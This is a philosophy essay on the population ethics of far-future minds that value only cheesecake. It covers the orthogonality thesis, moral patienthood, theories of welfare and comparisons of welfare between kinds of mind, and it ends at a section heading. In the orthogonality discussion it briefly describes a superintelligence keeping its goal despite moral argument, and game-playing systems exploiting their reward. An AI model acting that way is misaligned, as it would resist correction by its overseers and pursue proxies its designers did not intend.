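# Population ethics when most minds have trivial or alien values

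## The cheesecake future and the ideas needed to judge it

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many beings will exist, which ones, and how well their lives will go. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made it a subject in its own right. The field's standard examples involve humans, or creatures similar enough that nobody needs to ask what they care about. Such choices are harder to judge when the population consists of minds that matter morally and have good lives, but care only about something humans find worthless.

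Suppose that nearly all minds in the far future are at least as intelligent as humans and want only one thing for its own sake, which is for cheesecake to be made. There are trillions of these cheesecake minds. They may have to master chemistry, run dairies across whole planets and keep treaties with their neighbours, but they do all of this only to get more cheesecake. Humane values, meaning the mix of things humans tend to prize for their own sake (love, knowledge, beauty, play, fairness), matter to them only so far as they help produce cheesecake. Their lives still go well or badly for them, as ours do for us.

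Cheesecake is only a placeholder. Any goal that humans would still find worthless after careful thought would do as well.

### Where the example comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky used a giant cheesecake to illustrate a mistake about prediction in a chapter on artificial intelligence, which he drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). In the passage, which LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* reproduces, someone reasons that the size of cheesecake you can make depends on your intelligence, that a superintelligence could therefore make cheesecakes as big as cities, and that the future will be full of them. The argument omits whether the superintelligence would want to make cheesecake. Yudkowsky (2008) finds the same gap in arguments that people take more seriously, such as that we should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, or that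 we should build one because it could invent medicines that save millions of lives. Both need the further premise that the AI would decide to do these things. Colin Allen, in a comment printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), describes the fallacy as the mistake of thinking that a powerful intelligence will do something just because it could.

That passage has nothing to do with population ethics. Nobody in it has any welfare, and Yudkowsky does not ask whether a future of cheesecakes would be good.

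Yudkowsky imagined cheesecake-lovers who matter morally in a blog post of 28 December 2008, which MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Can't Unbirth a Child* dates and summarises. In the story, a lonely sentient AI makes trillions of companions, each a separate person. They are peaceful and support themselves. They can be happy or sad, and they care about one another and about how society treats them. They also care very strongly about making giant cheesecakes. They soon sue for legal rights and try to register to vote.

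So the sentient version is largely Yudkowsky's too. The cheesecake mind defined above adapts it by removing the affection and self-respect, leaving only the cheesecake. This changes what the example can test. Yudkowsky's creatures share a good deal with humans, so a reader who thinks well of their future may simply be responding to the friendships in it. Without the friendships, any remaining value has to come from the welfare of the minds or from the cheesecake.

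### Moral patients, welfare, axiology

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral patienthood* contrasts this with moral agency, the ability to judge right from wrong and act on reasons. A baby is not a moral agent, but moral agents should still care how it fares. Cheesecake minds are moral patients by stipulation, but they may or may not be moral agents. We can imagine them understanding an ethical argument without being moved by it.

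Philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral patient. Smithies argues in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* that a moral patient must be capable of pleasure or displeasure, while David Chalmers would also include "Vulcans", imagined creatures that are conscious but have no such feelings. To satisfy both views, suppose that cheesecake minds are conscious and have feelings, presumably including pleasure at a finished cheesecake. They can feel this pleasure without wanting cheesecake for the sake of it, just as a parent can be delighted by a child's recovery without having wanted the recovery for the sake of the delight.

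Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, not how useful it is to others or how admirable it looks from outside. A celebrated explorer may have been miserable all his life. Whether getting the one trivial thing you want is enough to make your life go well depends on the theory of welfare, which we discuss in the next section. For now, we will assume that cheesecake minds can have welfare above zero.

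An axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes, such as possible futures, by how good they are. It does not by itself determine what anyone should do.

### Why such a mind is conceivable

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). This claim, the orthogonality thesis, is the standard answer to the objection that the cheesecake case is incoherent because anything clever enough to fill the galaxy with cheesecake would surely see that cheesecake is not worth it. Bostrom's examples are an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that calculates digits of pi forever, and one that maximises the number of paperclips. The paperclip maximiser became the stock example of a powerful agent with a worthless goal, and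 *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Unlike a cheesecake mind, a paperclip maximiser might not be a moral patient.

Bostrom deliberately uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit calls this attitude irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a cheesecake mind might fail to respond to a reason that it ought to respond to and be no less intelligent.

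The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, facts alone could not make a mind stop wanting cheesecake. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. He also suggests that a system might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires, but this possibility is less useful here, because it is hard to say in what sense such a system would care about cheesecake.

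Bostrom notes that a very stupid mind could not hold very complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid would not stay clever for long. Neither limit applies to the cheesecake mind, whose goal is simple and gives it reason to stay clever. The thesis is about which minds are logically possible, not how easy they would be to build, though Bostrom does think a simple goal would be easier to build in than human-like values.

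Dung collects the main objections to the thesis in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a mind superior to ours in every kind of thinking would be superior in moral thinking too, and so would recognise that making paperclips is not worthwhile. Dung answers that a mind could recognise this without caring about it. It could write excellent ethics papers and go on making paperclips, because changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips, which is a worse outcome by the goal it already has. Peter Railton's objection is more empirical. Drawing partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, he suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common basis, in which case highly capable systems would tend to acquire both. Dung points out that this claim about what usually happens is strictly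 compatible with the thesis.

Olle Häggström's objection, as Dung reports it, draws on metaethics. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that sincerely judging "I ought to do this" necessarily brings some motivation to do it (philosophers call this last claim internalism). Then a superintelligence would have to be motivated to act morally. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and kept killing, an internalist would deny that it was making a sincere moral judgement, but the machine would be just as possible. This reply seems right, and it also applies to the cheesecake case.

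Dung draws positive evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise whatever reward its designers specify. Engineers can train the same kind of system on nearly any reward, and some game-playing systems have become very good at circling endlessly to collect points, which serves no purpose. This evidence is suggestive, but the skills involved are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether ability across a wide range of real-world tasks could also develop regardless of the reward.

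The most sweeping criticism comes from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which calls scenarios built on the orthogonality thesis highly unrealistic. It argues that because intelligence evolved, what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its knowledge and values are inseparable. This is plausible for evolved creatures, and Bostrom had already conceded something close to it when he said that an alien with an evolutionary history would probably care about food, injury and offspring. So if cheesecake minds ever exist, somebody probably made them. But the objection is about likelihood, and the cheesecake case requires only that one strange kind of mind be possible, which is much less than the orthogonality thesis claims. If the objection is right, the problem is less urgent in practice.

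Even if the thesis is true, it does not establish whether the being has welfare, because it covers only intelligence and goals. We would have to assume separately that a single mind could combine high intelligence, a goal concerned only with cheesecake, and a life that goes well for it.

### Three questions

People who argue about futures like this one often run three questions together.

- **Value:** how good is the future that contains these minds?
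- **Creation:** should anyone bring it about?
- **Treatment:** how should others treat the minds once they exist?

Yudkowsky's story of the cheesecake-lovers raises all three questions, about value, treatment and creation. He asks whether humans should be content with a galaxy given over almost entirely to cheesecake, and whether they would be right to keep the cheesecake-lovers down by force. He advises against creating them.

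A judgment about how good a future would be need not settle whether anyone has a duty to create it or how its inhabitants should be treated. A couple may be right not to have a child, but they would still have full parental duties if they had one. Someone might think a cheesecake future very good but deny that anyone has a duty to create it. Another person might think that future a waste and still hold that its inhabitants may not be pushed aside. *Population ethics without axiology*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the claim that nothing is intrinsically valuable and that ethics is about interests and goals, but it still includes a minimal rule about treatment (do not violate the goals of others). It keeps that rule separate from the more ambitious project of doing the most good.

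*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* discusses how much a future run by AIs with goals unlike ours would be worth. It suggests that many effective altruists rate such a future near zero because they picture a paperclip maximiser. Its evidence is a Twitter poll, so this explanation is little better than a guess. Still, the claim that an AI's goals are worthless is different from the claim that its life is worthless, and picturing a paperclip maximiser makes it easy to infer the second from the first. Another source of pessimism is the fragility of value, which a later section examines. This is roughly the idea that a future missing even one part of what humans prize might lose nearly all its worth.

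### Four worlds

Fixed numbers make it possible to compare what different axiologies imply about the same futures.

| World | Inhabitants | Number | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAN | Humans | 10¹⁰ | 80 |
| CHEESECAKE | Cheesecake minds | 10¹³ | 10 |
| BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE | Cheesecake minds | 10¹³ | 90 |
| MIXED | Humans | 10¹⁰ | 70 |
| | Cheesecake minds | 10¹³ | 10 |

MIXED contains ten billion humans, somewhat more than are alive today, and ten trillion cheesecake minds, a thousand times as many. The humans are therefore about 0.1% of the population, which happens to match the share of the galaxy left to human flourishing in Yudkowsky's story. Such numbers are not extreme by the standards of the literature. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could far outnumber humans, and that population size is only one of several ways they might get more benefit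 than humans do from each unit of resources.

The welfare figures cover whole lives. Zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. Everyone in all four worlds is above zero, so they all have lives worth living. A life at 80 contains eight times the welfare of a life at 10, whoever is living it. We assume that the worlds differ in no morally important way except in who lives there, how many of them there are, their welfare and what they care about.

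CHEESECAKE and BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE differ only in welfare, so anyone who judges them differently must be doing so because of welfare. BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE has more inhabitants than HUMAN and each is better off, so anyone who accepts the figures and still ranks HUMAN higher must be relying on something besides population size and welfare levels. Comparing MIXED with HUMAN tests how much it is worth to add cheesecake minds to a human world if this lowers the humans' welfare, by ten points each if they are the same people as in HUMAN. CHEESECAKE, with its enormous population at low welfare, resembles the future in Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", the best-known objection to adding up welfare.

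These numbers are all stipulated, and some are doubtful. Perhaps a life devoted to cheesecake could never reach 90, and there may be no fact about whether a cheesecake mind at 10 is worse off than a human at 80. Later sections discuss both possibilities.

### The rival axiologies

*Population Ethics*, an online survey article, gives simple formulas for the best-known views, where N is the number of individuals and Q is their average welfare. In its example, one group has a hundred people at welfare 10 and another has two hundred people at welfare 5. Both groups have a total welfare of 1,000, but the first has twice the average.

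- **Total view:** the better outcome is the one with the larger sum of welfare, N × Q.
- **Average view:** the better outcome is the one with the higher welfare per individual, Q.
- **Critical-level view:** a new life adds value only by the amount its welfare exceeds a fixed positive level α, which gives N × (Q − α).
- **Person-affecting view:** an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for someone, so creating a happy being is not in itself an improvement.
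- **Value pluralism:** outcomes are made better by several things, of which welfare is only one.

Variable-value theories follow the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Even the smallest of the four worlds has ten billion lives, so these theories would probably give much the same results here as the average view.

Value pluralism has no standard formula, because pluralists disagree about what matters besides welfare and how much each thing matters. *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* proposes a version that ranks a small population of creatures with humane values above a large population of creatures with simple ones, but accepts the simple ones as a replacement if the alternative is that nobody exists.

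## Whether a life spent on a trivial goal is good for the one who lives it

The welfare figures given for the four worlds assume that a cheesecake mind has welfare at all, and that a life of making cheesecake can reach 90, compared with 80 for a good human life. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and neither dispute depends on how many cheesecake minds there are.

### Which minds count

A mind that is conscious, makes its own plans and enjoys a finished cheesecake is a moral patient on every view discussed here. It is less clear whether two similar agents are moral patients. A Vulcan cheesecake mind is conscious and pursues cheesecake just as hard, but nothing ever pleases or displeases it. An unconscious cheesecake agent does the same planning and baking but experiences nothing.

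David Chalmers counts the Vulcan as a moral patient but not the unconscious agent, because he thinks consciousness is necessary and sufficient for being one. Smithies excludes both. He warns that it is easy to picture a Vulcan wrongly, and uses Fred Feldman's example of an injured motorcyclist who has taken an anaesthetic so strong that he feels no sensations, yet is pleased to have survived. A Vulcan lacks even that kind of pleasure. It also lacks felt desire, since Smithies thinks that feeling a desire for something partly consists in feeling pleasure at the thought of having it. So a Vulcan cheesecake mind would not yearn for the next cake or be glad when the last one set properly.

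Chalmers relies mainly on intuitions about killing. He says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for your own convenience, though rainforests are not moral patients. They matter because beings with welfare care about them, and Vulcans might matter in the same way. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, answers that even in a world where no feeling creature cares about Vulcans, it still seems wrong to kill them to provide treats for hamsters. Mogensen's argument is the stronger one, but Smithies also grants that consciousness may have some value of its own, as a living forest might, and destroying something valuable can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody.

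That last point depends on a distinction between what is good in itself and what is good *for* someone. Smithies illustrates it with a case from Andrew Lee, in which a world's only inhabitant experiences nothing but pain. You might marvel that consciousness had appeared there and still think the creature would be better off without it. Perhaps the worthlessness of cheesecake likewise makes a future worse without making anyone in it worse off.

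Mogensen defends a second route to moral status that does not depend on welfare. We have duties to let people run their own lives as well as duties to promote their welfare. It is wrong, for example, to slip undetectable amounts of meat into your vegan housemate's stew, even if the protein would do her good and her reasons for avoiding meat have nothing to do with her own good. Mogensen imagines an agent, Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She acts on rational reflection, her value judgements are reasonably accurate and she responds to them properly, she understands her options, and nobody has planted values in her that she cannot shed. These conditions are enough to make her autonomous, and none of them requires emotion. On most theories of welfare, though, a being with no emotions or other feelings cannot be benefited or harmed. Artemis could therefore be owed respect even if she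 has no welfare.

A Vulcan cheesecake mind probably fails Mogensen's conditions for autonomy. If cheesecake is worthless, the mind either seriously misjudges it as worth a whole life or pursues it despite knowing better. If somebody built the goal in and the mind cannot drop it, it also fails the condition about planted values. Mogensen says only that the conditions are sufficient, so a mind that fails them might still be autonomous, but the argument gives less secure grounds for protecting it than for protecting Artemis. Most people would presumably still object to killing it to give a hamster a huckleberry (Mogensen's example), which suggests that the conditions are stricter than moral status requires.

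| View | Feeling cheesecake mind | Vulcan cheesecake mind | Unconscious cheesecake agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness is enough (Chalmers) | Moral patient | Moral patient | Not a moral patient |
| Must feel pleasure or displeasure (Smithies) | Moral patient | Not a moral patient | Not a moral patient |
| Autonomy can also be enough (Mogensen) | Moral patient | Moral patient if autonomous | Open |

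Mogensen leaves the last case open because it is unclear how autonomy relates to consciousness. An unconscious agent could perhaps be autonomous and deserve respect, or autonomy might confer status only on conscious beings. Or perhaps nothing unconscious can be autonomous, for instance because justified beliefs about one's surroundings require conscious perception.

Whether a moral patient has welfare affects what others owe it. Mogensen points out that someone who asks for money to buy food has some claim on us, but someone who asks for money to give to their church does not, even if the church matters more to them than eating. A Vulcan cheesecake mind that asks us for cream is like the churchgoer. We may not kill it, and we should probably not interfere with its dairy, but we have no duty to supply the cream. Vulcans should also be left out of a population's average welfare rather than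 counted as zeros, because zero is a level of welfare, and adding ten trillion zeros would lower a positive average.

### One life under rival theories

On most theories, the feeling cheesecake mind has welfare, and the remaining question is how much. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes three kinds of theory. On hedonistic theories, the best thing for you is whatever makes your life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is whatever best fulfils your desires throughout your life. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for you whether or not you want them. There are also hybrid theories, on which a pleasure or desire counts fully, or counts at all, only if its object is worthwhile.

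We can compare them using one cheesecake mind, the baker. It spends a long life running a dairy and gets 100 units of pleasure from cheesecake and 10 units of displeasure, mostly from cakes that collapse. (Whether such units make sense for so strange a mind is a separate problem.) Nearly every cake it wants comes out well. It knows a lot of chemistry. It has business partners but no friends, and it has only ever listened to music to time its baking.

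A hedonist gives the baker 90, though this depends on what pleasure is. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, suggests that a pleasure is an experience you want because of how it feels. Taken strictly, this would mean the baker has no pleasures, since the only thing it wants for its own sake is cheesecake, not the experience of cheesecake. Crisp allows "liking" in place of wanting, and the baker can like how its work feels without making that feeling a goal. Crisp (2006), in *Hedonism reconsidered*, defends the more traditional view that enjoyment has a special feeling tone, and on that view the baker gets 90 without replacing wanting with liking.

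Crisp (1997) also gives a well-known case against counting only pleasure. In *Haydn and the Oyster*, you are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you a choice of two lives. You can be Joseph Haydn, who is successful, cheerful and popular, and dies at 77. Or you can be an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but who can live as long as you like. If Haydn's life is worth 80 units and the oyster's is worth a hundredth of a unit a year, the oyster's life is worth more once it lasts over 8,000 years. Most people would still choose Haydn, which suggests that something besides the quantity of pleasure matters.

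*Hedonism Reconsidered* replies on the hedonist's behalf that, although only enjoyment matters to welfare, some enjoyments are so much better than others that no amount of the lesser kind can match them. Someone who enjoys both cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice* may find that no amount of lemonade would make up for losing the novel, because she enjoys the novel's wit and syntax, which lemonade lacks. In a harder case, Crisp supposes that the angel will also rewrite your desires, so that you would strongly prefer the oyster's pleasures even after trying both kinds, and that this oyster is really a sort of human with an overwhelming taste for them. He concludes that the hedonist must accept that the oyster's life could then be better for you. He suggests that this seems wrong to us partly because we are judging it by our own strong preference for a life like Haydn's.

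The revised oyster is almost a cheesecake mind, so a hedonist who accepts the revised case has little reason to think less of the baker's life. The reply about lemonade does not support ranking the baker below a human either. It appeals to the preferences of someone who can enjoy both things, and the baker, after reading Jane Austen, would still prefer one good cheesecake to any number of novels. The original oyster's pleasures are faint, and it has almost no mental life. Neither is true of the baker, so you could reject the oyster's life for those reasons and still think well of the baker's.

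Desire theories have their own classic case, a man in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971) whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls thinks a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and careful thought about the consequences. The plan this man would choose centres on counting grass, so on this view counting grass is good for him.

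Rawls uses the grass-counter to show that his definition of a person's good would still work if what he calls the Aristotelian Principle were false. The principle says that humans generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. The grass-counter is an exception to it. Rawls had no particular wish to defend a life of counting grass. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he notes that we can call someone a good assassin without approving of assassination. Likewise, we can say that counting grass is good for this man without admiring it.

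Critics use the man as a counterexample. Parfit imagines that he knows he could make great progress in some useful part of applied mathematics, but prefers to go on counting. A theory that allows every conceivable desire might then imply that counting is better for him, which many people find hard to believe. Rawls can reply that he specified a man who by nature enjoys nothing else and cannot feasibly be changed. He also says that we would first look for other explanations, such as a neurotic fear of company. This suspicion is hard to put aside with a human, and it may explain much of our reluctance to accept that counting is good for him. It does not apply to the baker, which is not avoiding anyone and has no neglected capacity for other kinds of happiness. The critic can answer that a life can be poor even if its owner is not missing out on a better one, as an oyster's life is poor compared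 with Haydn's even though the oyster could never have been Haydn.

A desire theorist will probably give the baker about 90 as well, since it gets nearly everything it wants. This assumes that it wants a limited amount of cheesecake. If it wants as much as there could possibly be, its desire is hardly satisfied at all, however much is made.

Objective list theorists disagree about what goes on the list. Suppose it contains pleasure, knowledge, achievement and friendship, each worth up to 25 points. The baker might get 22 for pleasure, 13 for its knowledge of chemistry and nothing for friendship. Achievement is harder to score. Running dairies across a planet could earn all 25 points if difficulty is what matters, but it earns none if the result has to be worth having, so the total is between 35 and 60. Yudkowsky's original cheesecake-lovers would score higher because they care about one another.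 Their friendships might not all count, though. In *Does Having Deep Personal Relationships Constitute an Element of Well-Being?*, Hooker argues that a deep relationship adds to your welfare only if the other person merits your affection.

Giving the baker friends might not raise its score. Mogensen appeals to the popular idea that what is good for you has to resonate with you. On that view, a friendship that left the baker entirely cold would do nothing for it. Some perfectionists avoid lists and say that to flourish is to develop the capacities central to your nature, which the baker seems to do superbly. But according to Mogensen, philosophers such as Thomas Hurka and Richard Kraut tie the relevant kind of nature to living things. If so, a baker made of cells might flourish while an identical mind in a machine could not, which is hard to accept if they lead the same life.

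### Whether enjoyment has to be of something worthwhile

Hybrid theories would lower the baker's score the most. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), Fred Feldman describes a form of hedonism on which a pleasure's value depends on how much its object deserves to be enjoyed. We can represent this by multiplying the pleasure by a factor *w*, which ranges from 0 for an object that deserves no enjoyment to 1 for one that fully deserves it. If *w* is 0.1 for cheesecake, the baker's score falls from 90 to 9.

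It would be strange to say that misery over a collapsed cake is only a tenth as bad for the baker as it feels, just because the cake did not matter. But if we discount only the pleasures, the sum is 100 × 0.1 − 10 = 0. A life that felt wonderful nearly throughout is then no better for the baker than a life at the neutral level, and with slightly more displeasure it would be worse. Mogensen mentions Shelly Kagan's observation that theories of what is bad for us are much less developed than theories of what is good for us.

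On another hybrid view, which Parfit discusses near the end of his appendix, it is good for you to have something objectively worthwhile that you strongly want. The baker gets nothing good on this view, because the cheesecake it wants is not worthwhile, and it wants the knowledge it has, which is worthwhile, only as a means.

Hedonists doubt that this combination is stable. Crisp asks why appreciating something beautiful could not benefit you without any enjoyment, if appreciation adds to your welfare when you do enjoy it. To suggest that it could not, he describes a woman who writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries but enjoys none of it, and asks whether her life has any value for her. The multiplication rule fits this case well, since zero enjoyment gives zero whatever the value of *w*. But the rule only restates the hybrid view, and someone who thinks that only enjoyment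 makes a life good for the person living it will want to know why worth should count at all.

Richard Taylor's version of the Sisyphus myth bears on this disagreement. In the original, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever, and it rolls back down every time. In *The Meaning of Life*, Taylor (1967) calls this a perfect image of meaninglessness, then imagines that the gods implant a substance in Sisyphus that gives him an insatiable desire to roll stones. The stones still roll back, but he now thinks he is in heaven. Taylor says that his existence is as objectively pointless as before but has acquired a meaning *for him*.

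Taylor thinks Sisyphus is better off with an implanted desire to roll stones than he would be building a beautiful and lasting temple from them, even though the first life initially looks like a sad imitation of a meaningful one. Once he finished the temple, he would have nothing left to do but look at it for eternity, and Taylor thinks he would be infinitely bored. Taylor sees human lives as much the same, because most of what we build crumbles and what matters is that we have the will to build it. On this view, the baker's life is similar to ours, and the baker also has a cake at the end of each day.

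Susan Wolf rejects this in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). She argues that a life has meaning when someone finds fulfilment in things that are worthy of it, so feeling fulfilled is not enough. She suggests that the substance has either deluded the contented Sisyphus into seeing something in stone-rolling that is not there or dulled him too much to notice how boring it is. Neither explanation fits the baker very well, because it is extremely clever and may love cheesecake while seeing that it has no objective worth. Wolf could still say that the baker's life lacks meaning because cheesecake is unworthy. But she separates meaning from happiness, so you could accept her account of meaning and still hold that the baker's life, though meaningless, is very good for the baker.

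| Theory of welfare | Score for the baker |
|---|---|
| Hedonism | 90 |
| Desire satisfaction, if its appetite has a limit | About 90 |
| Objective list of four goods | 35 to 60 |
| Worth-adjusted hedonism (*w* = 0.1), all feelings discounted | 9 |
| Worth-adjusted hedonism (*w* = 0.1), only pleasures discounted | 0 |
| Worthwhile things that one also wants | 0 |

The lower figures are invented, and a different list or value of *w* would change them. A low score also depends on the judgment that cheesecake is not worth enjoying, which the baker would reject.

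### Cakes the baker never sees

The baker's goal is for cheesecake to exist. It does not have to taste the cheesecake or know about it. Suppose it sends a recipe to a distant colony, loses contact, and never learns that the colonists used the recipe to bake a cheesecake. Has the baker's life gone better because they did?

If a mind's trivial goal is achieved without its knowledge, a hedonist will say that this does not benefit the mind, because its experience has not changed. On the simplest desire theory, it does, because something the mind wanted has happened. Parfit imagines that you meet a stranger with a seemingly fatal disease, strongly want him to recover, and never see him again. He later recovers without your knowledge. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes your life go better, as the theory implies.

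The result is much stranger in a world where ten trillion minds all want cheesecake to exist. On the simplest desire theory, a single cake benefits them all, including those who live too far away ever to hear of it. Parfit suggests counting only desires about your own life. He describes an exile who tried to be a good parent and never learns that his children's lives have gone badly, partly because of mistakes he made. On this restricted theory, that can be bad for him, because he has failed at something he was trying to do with his life. By the same reasoning, the baker would benefit from the cake made with its recipe but not from a cake that strangers baked.

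We can also reverse the case, so that the baker has the experiences but there are no cakes. Robert Nozick's experience machine gives you any experiences you like while you float in a tank. Crisp compares a woman who loves people, writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries with someone who has had the same experiences on such a machine since birth. Hedonism implies that their lives go equally well, and Crisp admits that most of us will recoil from this. His reply is partly evolutionary. Early humans probably rewarded achievers with food and esteem, so we may have learned to value real accomplishment for reasons that do not show it to be good for us.

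A hedonist would give the baker a score of 90 in the machine, even with no cheesecake anywhere. The baker would refuse to get in, and Crisp's evolutionary story does not explain why, since the baker never learned to prize accomplishment and simply wants there to be cake. But the refusal shows only what the baker wants, which for a hedonist can differ from what is good for it. A mixed view would count only real cakes that the baker knows about and enjoys. This matches most people's reactions to the stranger and the machine, and it fits Mogensen's claim that a benefit must involve some feeling in the one who benefits. The mixed view would also lower the baker's score if most of its cakes go to places it never visits.

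### Desires that somebody installed

A cheesecake mind probably wants cheesecake because somebody made it that way. Parfit's drug case is the standard reason for thinking that this could matter. In it, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug and to give you all of it you will ever need. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if you do not satisfy it within an hour. The injections are not pleasant either.

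Parfit imagines offering to addict you to a drug and supply it every day for the rest of your life. If welfare were the sum of your fulfilled desires, this would benefit you greatly, since you would satisfy one more very strong desire every day. Parfit thinks that hardly anyone would welcome the offer. He suggests counting only "global" desires, which are about your life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people's global desire would be for a life without the addiction, even if they knew the supply would never run out.

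This fixes the theory's verdict on the addict but doesn't change the baker's score, because the baker would want its life as a whole to contain as much cheesecake as possible. A second proposal has the same result. Mogensen thinks that desire theorists should count only desires for things that attract us in a way we can feel. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to switch on any radio he finds switched off, though he does not enjoy it and sees no good in it. The addict seems similar to this man, except that the addict suffers for failing to act. The baker's desires would still count, because its cakes delight it.

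The addict also had other desires before the injection. So did Sisyphus before the gods treated him, and so did the soul whose tastes the angel offers to rewrite. In each case someone already exists who could object to the change, and some of our discomfort is presumably on that person's behalf. Nobody changed the baker's desires, so there was no earlier baker who wanted to be a composer. Rawls's grass-counter is closer to the baker, because his taste is part of his nature, and Rawls readily accepts that counting grass is good for him.

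None of us chose the processes that gave us our most basic desires, which is a reason to doubt that a desire counts for less when a designer chose it. Taylor makes a similar point about migrating birds, which spend their lives flying across the world and back only to produce more birds that will do the same. He says it would be no kindness to cage them with plenty of food, because flying is what they have it in them to do, as rolling stones was for Sisyphus. Unlike natural selection, a designer has purposes, and might wrong a creature by making it for bad ones, but it is difficult to see why this would make a satisfied life less good for the creature.

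The more serious problem is that a designer could choose desires that are trivially easy to satisfy. A mind might have only one wish, that seven be a prime number, and be overjoyed that it is. Simple desire theories imply that this mind's life goes perfectly, and requiring felt attraction does not avoid this implication, because the mind has that feeling too. A desire theorist can accept it, or can add a condition about which objects are worth wanting and so move towards the hybrid view. Hedonists similarly have to say that the mind's joy is as good for it as any other joy of the same strength.

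### What the figures in the four worlds mean

In the table of worlds, each inhabitant of BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE has a welfare of 90. For a hedonist, these are ten trillion minds very much like the baker. Someone who discounts all feelings about cheesecake by *w* = 0.1 would give the baker a welfare of 9, so a world full of bakers would rank slightly below CHEESECAKE, where each inhabitant has 10. To reach 90, each inhabitant would need 900 units of net pleasure, ten times what the baker gets. If *w* is 0, pleasure in cheesecake adds nothing to welfare, so BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE is possible only if its inhabitants have some other source of welfare.

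So two people can agree on how to add up or average welfare and still disagree about whether a galaxy of bakers is wonderful or worth nothing. Some people who dismiss the cheesecake future may do so because they reject the welfare score of 90. Others accept the score and still think the future is a poor one, so they need a different argument.

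## Comparing satisfaction between very different minds

People who agree on a theory of welfare can still disagree about whether a cheesecake mind's 10 and a human's 80 belong on the same scale. The table of worlds puts both on one scale by assumption. Without that assumption, neither the total view nor the average view can rank most of the four worlds.

### Zero and unit

Adding up welfare across two kinds of mind requires a shared unit, so that one point is worth as much for one kind as for the other. On the figures given, CHEESECAKE contains 10¹⁴ points of welfare and HUMAN contains 8 × 10¹¹, so CHEESECAKE has 125 times as many. If a human point were worth more than 125 cheesecake points, HUMAN would have the larger total.

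When the number of individuals varies, the total view also requires a shared zero. Suppose a score of 10 is actually the neutral level for a cheesecake mind. Then CHEESECAKE contains no welfare on balance, and if the neutral level is 11, its total is minus ten trillion. The average view is slightly less demanding, because it doesn't matter where zero is as long as humans and cheesecake minds have the same one. Adding five points to everyone's score raises every average by five and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if we lower only the cheesecake minds' scores by more than ten points, BLISSFUL CHEESECAKE drops below HUMAN.

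Preferences alone supply neither the unit nor the zero. The standard way to derive numbers from preferences, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. Suppose the baker is indifferent between one cake for certain and a coin toss for two cakes or none. We can represent this with a utility function that assigns 0 to no cakes, 1 to one cake and 2 to two. The numbers 100, 150 and 200 would work equally well, because one cake is still halfway between the others. In general, if a function U represents someone's preferences, so does aU + b, for any positive a and any b. Changing b moves the zero and changing a rescales the unit, but neither changes what the baker would choose.

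Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that this construction defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. They add that a 1953 theorem by John Harsanyi supports using a weighted sum of different people's utilities, under certain assumptions, but does not determine the weights.

We might try to find zero welfare by asking which life someone would consider no better than never existing, which is at least a start with humans. But the baker would accept agony or death for one more cake. Its answer would depend on how its life affects the supply of cake, and we would learn little from it about how the life goes for the baker. Hedonists can find zero more easily, because an experience can be neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open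 question whether our limited understanding of what makes lives go badly, apart from pain and unpleasantness, undermines our judgments about whose lifetime welfare is above zero.

### Ways of putting minds on one scale

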